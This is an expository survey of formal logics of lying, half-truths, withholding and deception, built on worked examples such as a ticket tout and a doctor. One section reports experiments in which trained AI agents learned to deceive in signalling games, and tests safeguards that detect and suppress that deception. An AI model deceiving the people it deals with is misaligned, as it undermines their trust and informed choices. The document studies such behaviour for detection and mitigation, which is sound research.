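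Under Ismail and Attia's definition, misleading does not require an intention to deceive, so even a faulty sensor can mislead. They rank 81 kinds of misleading event from 0 to 80 by how much they expect each to damage trust. An intention to harm matters most, then an intention to deceive, then whether the source believes *P*, and then the effect on the victim. A lie that intentionally deceives and hurts someone ranks at 80, and doing the same with a true statement ranks at 74. The numbers only give an order. Ismail and Attia have not tested the ranking, but it fits the finding that people resent palterers even though what palterers say is true.

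### What Pratt said and what he meant

FIDE's classification has a different problem with misleading truths because it uses only one proposition. Pratt palters by mentioning Smith's flattery to mislead Jones. He believes that Smith earned his promotion (*P*), so Isaac and Bridewell's table classifies him as a liar.

Pratt fits the row for paltering only if *P* concerns the literal content of his remark, as in "Smith does not flatter Bartleby". But the table also requires Jones to believe *P*, and nothing in the story suggests that Jones thinks Smith never flatters anyone. This reading of *P* also leaves out the promotion, which is what Pratt wants to mislead Jones about.

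Isaac and Bridewell recognise that the example requires separating the "colloquial meaning" of Pratt's remark, that Smith flattered Bartleby, from its "pragmatic meaning", that this is why he was promoted. FIDE's nested models have room for both. With *P* again as "Smith's promotion is merit-based" and *L* as "Smith flatters Bartleby", one could write:

(B Jones P)

(B Jones (B Pratt L))

(B Jones (G Pratt (B Jones not(P))))

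However, all three formulas would also be true if Pratt knew about the flattery but told Jones outright that Smith did not deserve the promotion. The palterer and the liar differ in what they say, so FIDE would need to record that Pratt said *L* and that he expected Jones to infer not(*P*) from it. BIC's half-truth formula records both.

Pratt's remark also complies with T, the norm of saying only what one believes. Isaac and Bridewell ask whether adding more of Grice's maxims to the norms would help FIDE represent deception. A norm of giving all the information the conversation requires would help here, because the palterer would violate it.

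### Withholding information

People can also mislead by saying nothing. Sakama and colleagues take their account of withholding information from Thomas Carson, who defines it as failing to offer information that would help someone acquire true beliefs or correct false ones. Their example is a job applicant who does not tell the employer about his criminal record. In BIC, *a* withholds *p* from *b* when *a* believes *p*, does not communicate it, and intends *b* not to believe it:

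WI_ab(p) = ¬C_ab p ∧ B_a p ∧ I_a ¬B_b p

The intention condition excludes people who forget. An applicant who never thinks to mention that he speaks Danish believes that he does and fails to say so, but he does not intend to keep the employer unaware of it. The intention can also concern the speaker's own views. A dinner guest who keeps quiet about politics may want to hide his views on taxes from his host without caring what she believes about taxes herself. Sakama and colleagues cover such cases by replacing I_a ¬B_b *p* with I_a ¬B_b B_a *p*.

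Carson distinguishes withholding information from concealing it, which requires doing something to stop a person from finding out. The tout withholds the opening hours if he does not mention them, and conceals them if he stands in front of the sign. BIC has no operator for actions of this kind, so the formula treats both cases alike.

Everyone who lies about *p* withholds ¬*p*:

1. A liar communicates *p*. By axiom D for communication, nobody communicates both *p* and ¬*p*, so ¬C_ab ¬*p*.
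2. A liar believes ¬*p*, by definition.
3. A liar intends *b* to believe *p*. Since nobody believes both *p* and ¬*p*, it is a theorem that if *b* believes *p*, then *b* does not believe ¬*p*. Agents intend what follows from their intentions, so I_a ¬B_b ¬*p*.

Similarly, anyone who tells a half-truth to get someone to believe *d* withholds ¬*d*. The definition of a half-truth includes ¬C_ab ¬*d* and B_a ¬*d*, and the intention I_a B_b *d* implies I_a ¬B_b ¬*d*, as it does for a lie.

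So John withholds the fact that his income will not be stable. The formula does not require him to withhold the bankruptcy, which explains why telling Mary about it doesn't cancel the half-truth. If he does withhold the bankruptcy (*q*), he also withholds *p* ∧ *q*, and in this sense he has told her the truth (*p*) but not the whole truth. The conjunction counts as withheld because he believes both halves, he cannot communicate it without communicating *q*, and Mary cannot believe it if she does not believe *q*.

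Sakama and colleagues advise agents not to lie, bullshit or withhold information if a half-truth would achieve the same objective. They prefer half-truths because the speaker says something he believes. But every half-truth withholds something, so an agent who follows this advice still withholds information from the hearer. The advice also favours the man with the peanut oil, who tells a half-truth, over one who refuses to discuss his recipe.

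Their formula for withholding *p* with an objective *e* has a further problem:

O-WI_ab(p, e) = I_a B_b e ∧ ¬B_a B_b e ∧ B_a(¬B_b p → B_b e) ∧ WI_ab(p)

Let *p* be "the applicant has a criminal record" and *e* be "the applicant has a clean record". The applicant believes the employer will think his record is clean unless she knows about it. If he is sure she does not know, he must believe she already thinks it is clean. But the formula includes ¬B_a B_b *e*, which means he does not believe this, so it applies only if he suspects she may already know. The formula therefore excludes most people who keep quiet for a purpose, because they want to leave a mistaken assumption undisturbed.

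### Expectations and duties

The formula for withholding information also covers many innocent silences. Someone planning a surprise party meets all three conditions, and so does a doctor protecting a patient's privacy. Sakama and colleagues mention a householder who refuses to tell a robber where the valuables are. According to Carson, withholding information is wrong when there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation that the person will provide it. Sakama and colleagues say that BIC cannot express any of these.

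This is not quite true of expectations. Suppose the tourist (*b*) tells her hotel clerk (*a*) that she is going to the museum, and he says nothing about its being closed that day (*r*). She may reason from his silence:

1. If the museum were closed, he would know: B_b(*r* → B_a *r*).
2. If he knew, he would tell me: B_b(B_a *r* → C_ab *r*).
3. He has not told me: B_b ¬C_ab *r*.
4. So it is not closed: B_b ¬*r*.

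The formula in step 2 represents an expectation in the sense of a prediction. It explains why only some people's silence misleads. A stranger at the bus stop may also know that the museum is closed, but the tourist does not expect him to tell her, so she concludes nothing from his silence.

BIC cannot express the other sense of expectation, in which the clerk owes her the information. In his review, Heidenreich describes an operator O, used in some logics, that means "it ought to be that". One could use it to define wrongful withholding as WI_ab(*p*) ∧ O C_ab *p*. The householder and the doctor would not meet this definition, because they have no duty to tell. The job applicant might meet it, depending on the law and on what the employer had asked.

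Silence can do harm even when it is well meant. In one of Ismail and Attia's examples, Steve and Ashley apply for the same internship, and the interviewers say they will email the winner. Steve gets the email, but when Ashley asks, he keeps it from her to spare her feelings. She keeps waiting and misses the chance to apply for another internship.

### Keeping someone ignorant

Philosophers disagree about whether keeping someone ignorant can count as deceiving them. Suppose a man hides part of the newspaper so that his wife won't read about an earthquake in a distant country. On Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's account, he deceives her because he prevents her from acquiring a true belief. James Mahon would say that the man has only kept her ignorant, because she has not acquired a false belief.

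In BIC, the intention to keep someone ignorant of *p* is I_a ¬B_b *p*, and the intention that they believe the opposite is I_a B_b ¬*p*. The second implies the first, but not the reverse. According to Heidenreich, *The Many Faces of Deception* (Sakama and Caminada, 2010) uses the stronger intention in its definition of withholding information, which amounts to ¬C_ab *p* ∧ B_a *p* ∧ I_a B_b ¬*p*. The man with the newspaper does not meet this definition if he only wants his wife not to think about earthquakes. He does meet the 2014 definition, so the older one is the one that fits Mahon's view of deception.

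Sakama's *Dishonest Reasoning by Abduction* makes a related distinction between dishonesty that leads people to wrong conclusions and dishonesty that keeps them from finding a correct explanation. A mechanic who says nothing about a loose cable may not care why the owner thinks her car won't start, as long as she doesn't find the cause and fix it herself.

Don Fallis argued in 2020 that keeping someone in the dark about something means intentionally causing them not to have a true belief about it. On this account, any method counts, including lying. But the attempt must succeed, whereas the BIC formula requires only an intention. If the employer finds the applicant's conviction in a public register, he has withheld it from her but has not kept her in the dark.

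Ignorance and false belief often go together, because people rarely suspend judgement about things they take for granted. An employer who hears nothing about a conviction will usually assume that there isn't one, and the guest of honour at a surprise party will assume that nobody has planned anything. If the person keeping quiet intends the false belief, both sides can agree that the aim is to deceive. They disagree mainly about secrets on which the other person has no default assumption. Someone who keeps his PIN from a thief does not need the thief to believe in a wrong number, and it would be odd to say that he had deceived the thief.

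## Intention to deceive: what the operators capture and miss

Whether keeping a secret is deceptive depends partly on the secret-keeper's intentions. BIC represents the speaker's intention that the hearer believe *p* as I_a B_b *p*. Honest speakers also satisfy this formula. The resident, for example, wants the tourist to believe him. The formula expresses an intention to deceive only when combined with B_a ¬*p*, the speaker's belief that *p* is false.

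Even then, BIC does not connect the intention with the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes intending to do something later, acting with a further intention, and acting intentionally. The traditional definition of lying concerns the second, because a liar makes a statement in order to be believed. BIC joins the communication, C_ab *p*, and the intention, I_a B_b *p*, only with "and". Suppose the tout expects the tourist to ignore him and relies on a forged poster to convince her that the museum is open. If he also tells her that it is open, just to fill a silence, he meets BIC's definition of a lie, although he does not say it in order to be believed.

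The formula also doesn't require the tout to intend that the tourist's belief be false. In the three-world model, his intention arrow leads to *u*, where the museum is closed and she believes that it is open. If the arrow led to *v*, he would also intend the museum to be open, and he would still be lying. This seems right, since he would be glad if the museum changed its hours and made his tickets valid.

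### Side effects

Intention in BIC obeys axiom K and the rule about theorems, so agents intend every theorem and every logical consequence of what they intend. If the tout intends the tourist to believe that the museum is open, he also intends her to believe that she believes it, by axiom 4. He also intends that the museum be either open or not open, which he cannot affect. Sakama and colleagues explain the rule by saying that theorems hold in every state of affairs an agent might intend to bring about. That is true, but I_a then covers everything that holds in all the intended worlds, including things the agent is not trying to achieve.

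A different question is whether people intend the consequences they merely foresee. Computer scientists call this the side-effect problem, or the package deal problem. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) give the example of a dental patient, who can intend to go to the dentist, and believe the visit will hurt, without intending the pain.

BIC gives the same result. Let *g* be "the patient goes to the dentist" and *h* be "the patient is in pain". I_a *g* and B_a(*g* → *h*) together imply nothing about I_a *h*, because the patient believes that *g* implies *h* but does not intend it. Her intention arrow can lead to a world where the visit is painless, even though her beliefs rule that world out. BIC therefore includes logical side effects among an agent's intentions, but not those that depend on the agent's beliefs about the world.

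### A doctor who foresees a false belief

This distinction matters for deception when a speaker knows that a true statement will mislead the listener. For example, a doctor phones a patient with migraines to tell her that her new medicine is an epilepsy drug (*p*), because she must not combine it with her sleeping pills. He foresees that she will conclude she has epilepsy (*q*), which he believes is false. He has only a minute and plans to explain at her appointment the next day.

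The doctor meets every condition for a half-truth except I_a B_b *q*. He sincerely communicates *p* and wants her to believe it. He believes that she accepts *p* → *q*, doesn't believe that she already accepts *q*, believes ¬*q*, and does not tell her so. But his intention arrow can lead to a world where she knows what the medicine is and draws no wrong conclusion from it, and in that model he does not intend to deceive her.

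That is the right answer, but BIC reaches it only because the modeller drew the intention arrow that way. John, who told Mary about his permanent position, has the same pattern of beliefs and also says something true. Only his intention arrows differ, because they lead to worlds where Mary believes that his income will be stable. The logic doesn't explain why the arrows differ or how anyone could find out.

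One could try to tie intention more closely to belief by requiring every intended world to be one that the agent considers possible. Agents would then intend everything they believe, and the doctor would intend to deceive:

1. He believes that the patient accepts *p* → *q*, so he also intends this: I_a B_b(*p* → *q*).
2. He intends her to believe *p*: I_a B_b *p*.
3. Believing both would commit her to *q*, and he intends what follows from his intentions. So I_a B_b *q*.

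The requirement would also make most lies impossible. The tout believes that the tourist does not yet think the museum is open, so he would have to intend that she not think it is open. BIC cannot express that he believes one thing about what she thinks now and intends another about what she will think a moment later.

### Intention as a persistent goal

*Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) uses a logic that represents time. Its main operators for mental states are BEL, for what an agent believes, and GOAL, for what is true in all the futures that the agent has chosen to pursue. Agents can choose only futures that they consider possible. The doctor is certain that the patient will misunderstand, so the patient misunderstands in every future the doctor can choose, and GOAL applies to the misunderstanding too.

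To exclude such effects from his intentions, Cohen and Levesque add commitment. An agent *x* has a persistent goal that φ under three conditions:

- (GOAL x (LATER φ)): the agent has chosen that φ will be true later.
- (BEL x ¬φ): the agent believes that φ is not true yet.
- (BEFORE ((BEL x φ) ∨ (BEL x □¬φ)) ¬(GOAL x (LATER φ))): the agent will not give up this choice before believing either that φ has come true or that it never will (□¬φ).

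An intention to bring about φ is a persistent goal of having done something that brings about φ. Just before acting, the agent must believe that some action of theirs will bring about φ, and must accept that the one they are about to take might do so.

Suppose a nurse tells the doctor that the patient may have read about the drug's other uses. The doctor is no longer certain that the patient will misunderstand, so he stops choosing that she will, although he still thinks she might. He was never committed to her having a false belief, so he never intended it.

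In *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) admit that the theory excludes side effects "for the wrong reasons", and cite Francesco Orilia's argument that some of the problem remains. The theory excludes the patient's false belief from the doctor's persistent goals only because his expectations might change. If he were certain at every moment that she would believe *q* exactly when she believed *p*, he could not drop one choice without dropping the other. Her false belief would then be a persistent goal of his, however much he regretted it.

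Munindar Singh raised three other objections in 1992, all to consequences of the theory's assumptions. First, a persistent goal can come true without the agent doing anything about it. Second, nobody can intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because to have a persistent goal, an agent must believe they have not just achieved it. For example, the tout could not intentionally repeat "It's open" to a tourist who looked doubtful. Third, people cannot pursue several intentions at once unless they know in advance how to fit all the steps together.

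Creel and colleagues answer the first objection by assuming that agents do not put off their goals forever. For the second, they require an intended action to have an intended outcome, so the tout can say "It's open" once to inform the tourist and again to overcome her doubts. For the third, they separate a weak intention, which needs no complete plan, from a strong one, which requires the agent to believe that a present action will succeed. The strong version does not suit lying, because a tout who hopes the tourist will believe him, but thinks she probably won't, is lying without a strong intention to convince her.

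*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) treats intention as equal in status to belief and desire, rather than as built from other attitudes. BIC also takes intention as basic, which avoids the complications of persistent goals but leaves the difference between John and the doctor unexplained.

### Hidden intentions

Agents in BIC are never wrong about their own intentions. The bridge axiom I_a *p* → B_a I_a *p* makes them aware of every intention they have, and its negative counterpart makes them aware of every intention they lack.

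People are not always clear about their motives. A man may exaggerate his part in a rescue and sincerely think he is only making the story livelier, although his friends can see that he wants them to admire his courage. If he believes he does not intend them to take the exaggeration seriously, then in BIC he does not intend it. Since he knows that what he says is false, he would count as telling a tall tale rather than lying.

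Without these two axioms, he could intend his friends to believe him and not be aware of that intention. But then liars would not always believe that they were lying, because that result depends on the first axiom. They would still know what they were saying and that they thought it false.

### Lying to oneself

BIC can represent self-deception as a lie in which the speaker and hearer are the same person. Sakama and colleagues quote a definition of self-deception as lying to oneself, where a person "persuades himself to believe what he knows is not so". They prove that nobody can do this under rational balance, B_a *p* → ¬I_a ¬B_a *p*, the assumption that people do not intend to give up their beliefs. The proof relies on logical side effects. Agents intend every theorem, including B_a *p* → ¬B_a ¬*p*, so a man who intends to believe *p* also intends not to believe ¬*p*. If he is lying, he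 already believes ¬*p*, so he intends to give up a belief, which rational balance forbids.

Similar proofs show that a rationally balanced person cannot withhold information from himself or mislead himself with a half-truth, but he can bullshit to himself. For example, a man who has no idea whether he locked the front door can tell himself that he did, intending to believe it. This intention does not conflict with rational balance because he has no contrary belief to get rid of.

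Without rational balance, a two-world model can represent a man lying to himself. At the real world, *p* is false and his belief arrow points back to the same world. His intention and communication arrows lead from both worlds to the second, where *p* is true and he believes it. But he would still be fully aware of the lie, since liars in BIC believe that they are lying. People usually think of self-deception as something the deceiver fails to notice, and the axioms about knowing one's own intentions exclude this whether or not the agent is balanced.

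Rational balance also excludes a sensible way to trick oneself. A man who is always late writes in his diary that next week's ten o'clock meeting is at nine, hoping to forget by then that he changed the time. He believes that the meeting is not at nine and wants to lose that belief, but this is not irrational. A logic with time could distinguish what he intends to believe next week from what he believes as he writes.

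### Intention as a reason for choosing

A newer approach defines intention by what would have changed an agent's choice. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that people intend an outcome of an action if they would not have acted had the action not affected that outcome. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, 2023) bases a definition of deception on a similar idea. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) then gives a more precise account of intention.

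In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would not start the fire if he were guaranteed the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

The full definition uses a causal model, which is a network of variables linked by cause and effect. Some variables represent chance events, some the agent's decisions, and some its utility, a number measuring how good the result is for the agent. A policy specifies what the agent does in each situation that it can observe, and a setting fixes everything that is left to chance. An agent with policy π intentionally causes an outcome O in setting *e* if three conditions hold:

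1. O belongs to a set of outcomes Y. Each outcome in Y comes with a set of settings, and the settings for O include *e*.
2. Some alternative policy π′ would be at least as good as π if the outcomes in Y were guaranteed in those settings: EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed as under π).
3. No smaller set of outcomes or settings would be enough for condition 2.

EU is expected utility, the average utility over all settings, weighted by their probabilities. The set Y allows for several reasons at once. Someone may give to charity to help people, impress friends and save tax, when no two of these reasons would be enough. The donor then intends all three outcomes. The donor also gets a newsletter, but condition 3 excludes it because getting the newsletter makes no difference to the choice.

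This definition settles two questions that BIC leaves to whoever builds the model. Ward and colleagues prove that agents can intentionally cause only outcomes they think they can influence. The crime boss therefore cannot intentionally make the undercover agent believe there are no informants if he thinks the agent will reject this whatever he says. A liar also doesn't need to be confident, since a tout who expects one tourist in ten to believe him can still intend to cause the belief in the settings where the tourist believes him.

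Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gives stranger results. Under it, an agent intends an outcome only if that is the best outcome the action might have. Ward and colleagues object with the example of an app that recommends addictive videos to keep people watching. The app does best when a user happens to fall asleep with it running, so by this definition it intends people to watch only in that case, which it cannot influence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner themselves say that "hopes" may be a better word than "intends" when the outcome is a matter of luck, such as winning a lottery.

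### Deception in a war game

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the 2023 definition of deception. A signaller deceives a target about a proposition φ if:

- the signaller intentionally causes the target's decision;
- the target believes φ, and φ is false;
- the signaller does not believe φ.

Belief is also defined by behaviour here. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ was false.

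In their war game, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. The signaller knows which, and either defends or retreats. The target sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The target gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone.

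If the signaller always defends, the target does best to attack only those who retreat. The table compares always defending with the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak.

| Signaller's policy | Payoff if strong | Payoff if weak | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, with no attack guaranteed | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

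Always defending beats honesty by 0.1. But if the target were certain not to attack, honesty would be better, so the signaller's reason for defending is to prevent an attack. The signaller needs to defend to prevent an attack only when it is weak, since the target never attacks an honest signaller who is strong. So by condition 3, the signaller intentionally prevents an attack only when it is weak.

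In that case the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong. It does not attack, just as if it had observed a strong signaller, and it would have attacked if it had observed a weak one. The signaller does not believe that it is strong, because it would defend either way. All three conditions hold, so this is deception.

The weak signaller has observed that it is weak. By the same test, however, it has no belief about its strength, because its policy does not depend on its strength. In BIC, one would naturally say that the signaller believes it is weak and is lying. The causal definition cannot distinguish lying from bullshit here, and requires only that the signaller not believe φ.

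The result also depends on the choice of alternative. Always retreating would earn an average of 2.1 points even if an attack were ruled out, which is still less than 2.9. If that policy were the only alternative, the signaller would not count as intending to prevent an attack. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this kind of dependence. In their example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only intends to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay that would have pleased his parents.

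### Experiments with the causal definitions

Sahbane and colleagues trained simple agents on the war game and on a second game, in which the target guesses a number that only the signaller can see. The signaller gains when the guess is right, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong guess. Without a safeguard, the agents learned to deceive in both games.

One safeguard, called path-specific objectives, removes the signaller's influence on the target during training. It produced the best honest policy in the war game, but in the guessing game the agent learned nothing, because influencing the target was the only way to earn points. The other safeguard, shielding, checks each new policy and rejects it if it meets the definition of deception. It produced the best honest policy in both games, but the check goes through every possible setting, which is feasible only in very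 small games. Shielding also needs a safe policy to start from.

Ward and colleagues also give a test that does not require knowing an agent's goals. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes its behaviour. They apply the test to agents trained on the video game CoinRun, where the player must reach a coin. One agent had always found the coin at the far end of the level during training. When experimenters put the coin right in front of it, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin.

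The test is equivalent to the full definition if the agent always makes the best possible choice, however its circumstances change, and changes policy only to gain more. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far this is true of systems such as language models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that research on AI scheming relies too much on anecdotes and lacks proper controls. Ward and colleagues' test has a control, because it compares behaviour with and without a guaranteed outcome, but their demonstrations on GPT-4 are only a few example conversations.

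### The doctor's reasons

The causal definition can explain why the doctor does not intend to deceive his patient. Suppose he assigns 10 points to her avoiding the dangerous combination of drugs. He subtracts 3 points because her false belief that she has epilepsy would make her give up driving, and 1 point for the phone call. Calling is then worth 6 points and not calling is worth 0.

If she were certain to avoid the combination anyway, not calling would be worth 10, so getting her to avoid it is his reason for calling. If she were certain only to give up driving, not calling would be worth −3. So he intends her to avoid the combination but not to give up driving. Her false belief shows only in her decision about driving, so he does not deceive her.

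But this depends on treating her behaviour as two decisions. Suppose the model has a single decision, with "avoid the combination and give up driving" as one option. If that option were guaranteed, not calling would be worth 7 points, which is more than 6. The doctor now intentionally causes her decision, she has a false belief that affects it, and he does not share that belief, so he deceives her by the 2023 definition. The problem is that the definition requires an intention to cause the decision, whereas I_a B_b *q* is an intention about the belief itself.

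Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same sensitivity in a version of the trolley problem where someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track so that hitting one man will stop it before it kills five. That person intends to hit the man but not to kill him if the model has separate variables for the hit and the death, but intends the death too if one variable covers both.

Their theory has no degrees of intention, but it does have degrees of blameworthiness, which an agent can have for effects that were not intended. The degree for choosing action *a* over *a*′ is:

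δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here δ is how much more likely *a* makes the bad outcome than the alternative does, *c* is the cost of each action, and N is a number larger than any of the costs. The larger N is, the less the costs reduce blame. Suppose the patient has a 90% chance of wrongly concluding that she has epilepsy if the doctor gives no explanation, and a 10% chance if he gives one. If explaining costs 2 points more and N is 10, his degree of blameworthiness for not explaining, relative to explaining, is (0.9 − 0.1) × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.64.

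An agent's overall degree is the highest degree across all the alternatives. If the doctor had not called, the patient would have had no reason to think she had epilepsy. This alternative raises the doctor's degree to 0.9, unless the model includes the danger to her as a cost of not calling.

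## Successful deception: what the hearer comes to believe

The tout lies to the tourist whether or not she believes him, but he deceives her only if he succeeds. James Mahon, whom Sakama and colleagues quote, calls deceiving a perlocutionary act, one that consists in having an effect on someone, as persuading and frightening do. BIC's formulas for dishonesty describe only the speaker's beliefs, intentions and communication, which stay the same even if the tourist doesn't believe the tout.

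### Belief without a cause

The simplest remedy is to add the hearer's belief to the formula. Barry O'Neill defines deception this way:

DEC_ab(p) = I_a B_b p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ B_b p

Suppose the tourist has read in an old guidebook that the museum is open on Mondays (*p*). The tout intends to convince her of the same thing but has not yet spoken to her. He already meets all three conditions, which Sakama and colleagues call "rather odd". Adding C_ab *p* as a condition would not help, because he could tell her that the museum is open while she ignores him and goes on trusting her guidebook.

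In 1998 Firozabadi and colleagues, who wanted to detect fraud in trade procedures, used an operator for agency that comes from the logician Ingmar Pörn. E_a *q* means that *a* brings it about that *q*. They count an agent as deceptive in either of two cases:

- B_a ¬p ∧ E_a B_b p: *a* believes that *p* is false and makes *b* believe it.
- ¬B_a p ∧ E_a B_b p: *a* does not believe *p* and makes *b* believe it.

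The tout across the square meets neither condition, since the guidebook brought about the tourist's belief. But the formulas do not require intention, so under them a hotel porter who forgets to switch off the light in the bar, and so makes a guest think the bar is open, deceives her. Firozabadi and colleagues also give versions with a weaker operator, H_a, for attempting to bring something about. These define attempted deception, since they cover agents who try to deceive and fail.

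E_a also leaves out how the agent produces the belief. Jones and Firozabadi added this in 2001:

¬B_a p ∧ E_a B_b E_a m ∧ (((E_a m ⇒_s O p) ∧ B_b E_a m) → B_b p)

An exporter (*a*) has shipped nothing, and a bank (*b*) pays when it sees a shipping document. The symbol *m* stands for "there is a valid shipping document" and *p* for "the goods are on board". The exporter does not believe *p*, but he makes the bank believe he has produced *m*. The arrow ⇒_s means "counts as, under the rules of institution *s*", and O means "it ought to be that". If producing the document counts, under the rules of trade, as showing that the goods ought to be on board, the bank concludes that they are. The formula does not require the exporter to produce a valid document, so it covers forgeries.

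Georg Meggle's definition, from 2000, uses a message *m* as the evidence and restores the intention:

I_a B_b p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ C_ab m ∧ B_a(C_ab m → B_b p) ∧ (C_ab m → B_b p)

The last part is meant to express that the message produces the belief. But if → is the ordinary conditional, then given C_ab *m*, this part requires only B_b *p*, whatever caused the belief. So the tout still meets Meggle's definition if he tells the tourist that the museum is open and expects her to believe him, but she ignores him and believes it because of her guidebook.

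### A causal connective

Sakama and colleagues suggest adding a different arrow to BIC, where *p* ⇒ *q* means that *q* is a consequence of *p*. It implies that *p* and *q* are both true, but two sentences can be true without one being a consequence of the other. Each kind of dishonesty then has a successful version:

| Deception by | Formula |
|---|---|
| Lying | LIE_ab(p) ⇒ B_b p |
| Bullshitting | I-BS_ab(p) ⇒ B_b p |
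| Withholding information | WI_ab(p) ⇒ B_b ¬p |
| Half-truth | HT_ab(p, d) ⇒ B_b d |

The tourist with the guidebook believes *p* and the tout has lied to her about it, but he has not deceived her, because her belief is not a consequence of his lie. If she had begun to doubt the guidebook and his lie restored her trust in it, he has deceived her. The formulas don't specify what the hearer believed beforehand, so they cover people who keep a belief because of a lie as well as people who acquire one.

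In the formula for withholding, the effect is stronger than the intention. Under this formula, the husband who hid part of the newspaper has deceived his wife if she concludes from the rest that there was no earthquake, even if he never intended her to believe anything false.

A lie can also lead to a false belief without the hearer believing the liar. Suppose the tourist distrusts the tout, checks the museum's sign, and misreads it as "open Mondays". She would not have looked if he had not lied, so her false belief is in one sense a consequence of his lie. But she bases it on the sign and not on his word, so it would be strange to say that he deceived her. Whether ⇒ holds here depends on details of the logic that Sakama and colleagues leave open.

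Chiaki Sakama's later epistemic causal logic gives each belief a time, so that a statement at one moment can cause a belief at the next. It distinguishes deception by lying, by bluffing, by telling the truth and by omission, according to whether the speaker says anything and whether he believes it. It also covers indirect deception. If the tourist sincerely repeats the tout's claim to a friend, the friend ends up with a false belief that began with the tout.

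### Eight forms of deception

All lies are lies of commission, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan held that people can also deceive by omission. They distinguished four effects on the hearer, each of which can come about by commission or omission, making eight forms of deception. Sakama and Caminada wrote these as formulas using E_a and a second operator, F_a, which means letting something continue as it was. In Heidenreich's transcription, the four forms by commission begin B_a ¬*p* ∧ C_ab *p* → and the four by omission begin B_a ¬*p* ∧ ¬C_ab ¬*p* →, with the effect after the arrow. In the table, *p* is again "the museum is open on Mondays".

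| Effect | Formula | By commission: the tout says it is open | By omission: he does not say it is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a false belief | E_a B_b p | She had no view and believes him | She sees a queue for a bus tour and takes it for the museum's |
| Keeping a false belief | F_a B_b p | She thought so already, and he confirms it | She thought so already, and he does not correct her |
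| Removing a true belief | E_a ¬B_b ¬p | She thought it was closed and is now unsure | She is starting to doubt that it is closed, and he does not reassure her |
| Preventing a true belief | F_a ¬B_b ¬p | She was about to infer from the dark windows that it was closed | She has no view, and he leaves her without one |

The arrow in these formulas has to express causation. If it were the ordinary conditional, which is true whenever its first half is false, every honest speaker would satisfy all four formulas for commission just by not saying anything he believed false. The causal reading also fits Sakama and Caminada's description of deception as a form of nonmonotonic reasoning about causes.

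In the last two rows, the tourist need not believe anything false, so Mahon would not call these cases deception. Sakama and Caminada also have versions with the intention I_a B_b *p*. The third-row version describes a tout who wanted to convince the tourist that the museum was open but only made her doubt that it was closed. On Mahon's view, he has not deceived her yet.

### Heidenreich's test

Heidenreich tested definitions of deception as well as definitions of lying. He holds that a correct definition of deception must require an addressee, a speaker who believes that *p* is false or at least does not believe it, and an intention to deceive. It must also require that the deception succeed and that the hearer come to believe *p* because of evidence the deceiver provides. It must not require a statement, because people can deceive with clothes or gestures. All the definitions include the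 addressee and the speaker's lack of belief, so the table shows only the other criteria.

| Definition | Intention | Evidence | Success | No statement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firozabadi and colleagues, with E | no | no | yes | yes |
| Firozabadi and colleagues, with H | no | no | no | yes |
| Meggle | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Jones and Firozabadi | no | yes | yes | yes |
| O'Neill | yes | no | yes | yes |
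| Sakama and colleagues (2010), later relabelled as a half-truth | yes | yes | no | no |
| Sakama and Caminada | yes | no | yes | yes |

No definition meets all the criteria. Heidenreich considers those of Meggle, Jones and Firozabadi, and Sakama and Caminada the most suitable, because each lacks only one. He finds that O'Neill's also lacks only one, but because it does not require evidence, it counts the tout across the square as a deceiver. Some omissions matter more than others. Jones and Firozabadi leave out only the intention, which some philosophers do not require.

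None of the criteria requires *p* to be false. If the guards believed Sartre's prisoner, he meets every criterion and also satisfies the formula for deception by lying, although what he told them about his comrade was true. Augustine discussed such cases around 395, in a passage that *On the Logic of Lying* (van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, 2010) quotes at length. He concluded that someone who unintentionally tells the truth deceives people only about what he thinks. On this view, the prisoner deceives the guards only about B_a *p*, because they wrongly suppose that he believed what he told them. Adding ¬*p* to the formulas would give Augustine's result.

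### A lie as a change to the hearer's model

Sakama and colleagues note that a temporal or dynamic logic would suit changes in belief better than BIC does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* describes the field as the study of modal logics of model change. In these logics, an event turns one possible-worlds model into another, and formulas describe what is true after the event.

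The logician Hans van Ditmarsch (2013), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, applies this to one agent lying to another. He leaves out the intention to deceive and classifies announcements of *p* by a precondition, which must be true before the speaker talks:

| Announcement | Precondition | Nearest notion in BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | B_a p | sincere communication |
| Lying | B_a ¬p | lie, without the intention |
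| Bluffing | ¬B_a p ∧ ¬B_a ¬p | bullshit |

All three have the same effect. The speaker's belief arrows don't change, but the hearer loses every arrow to a world where the speaker does not believe *p*, which means she takes him to be sincere.

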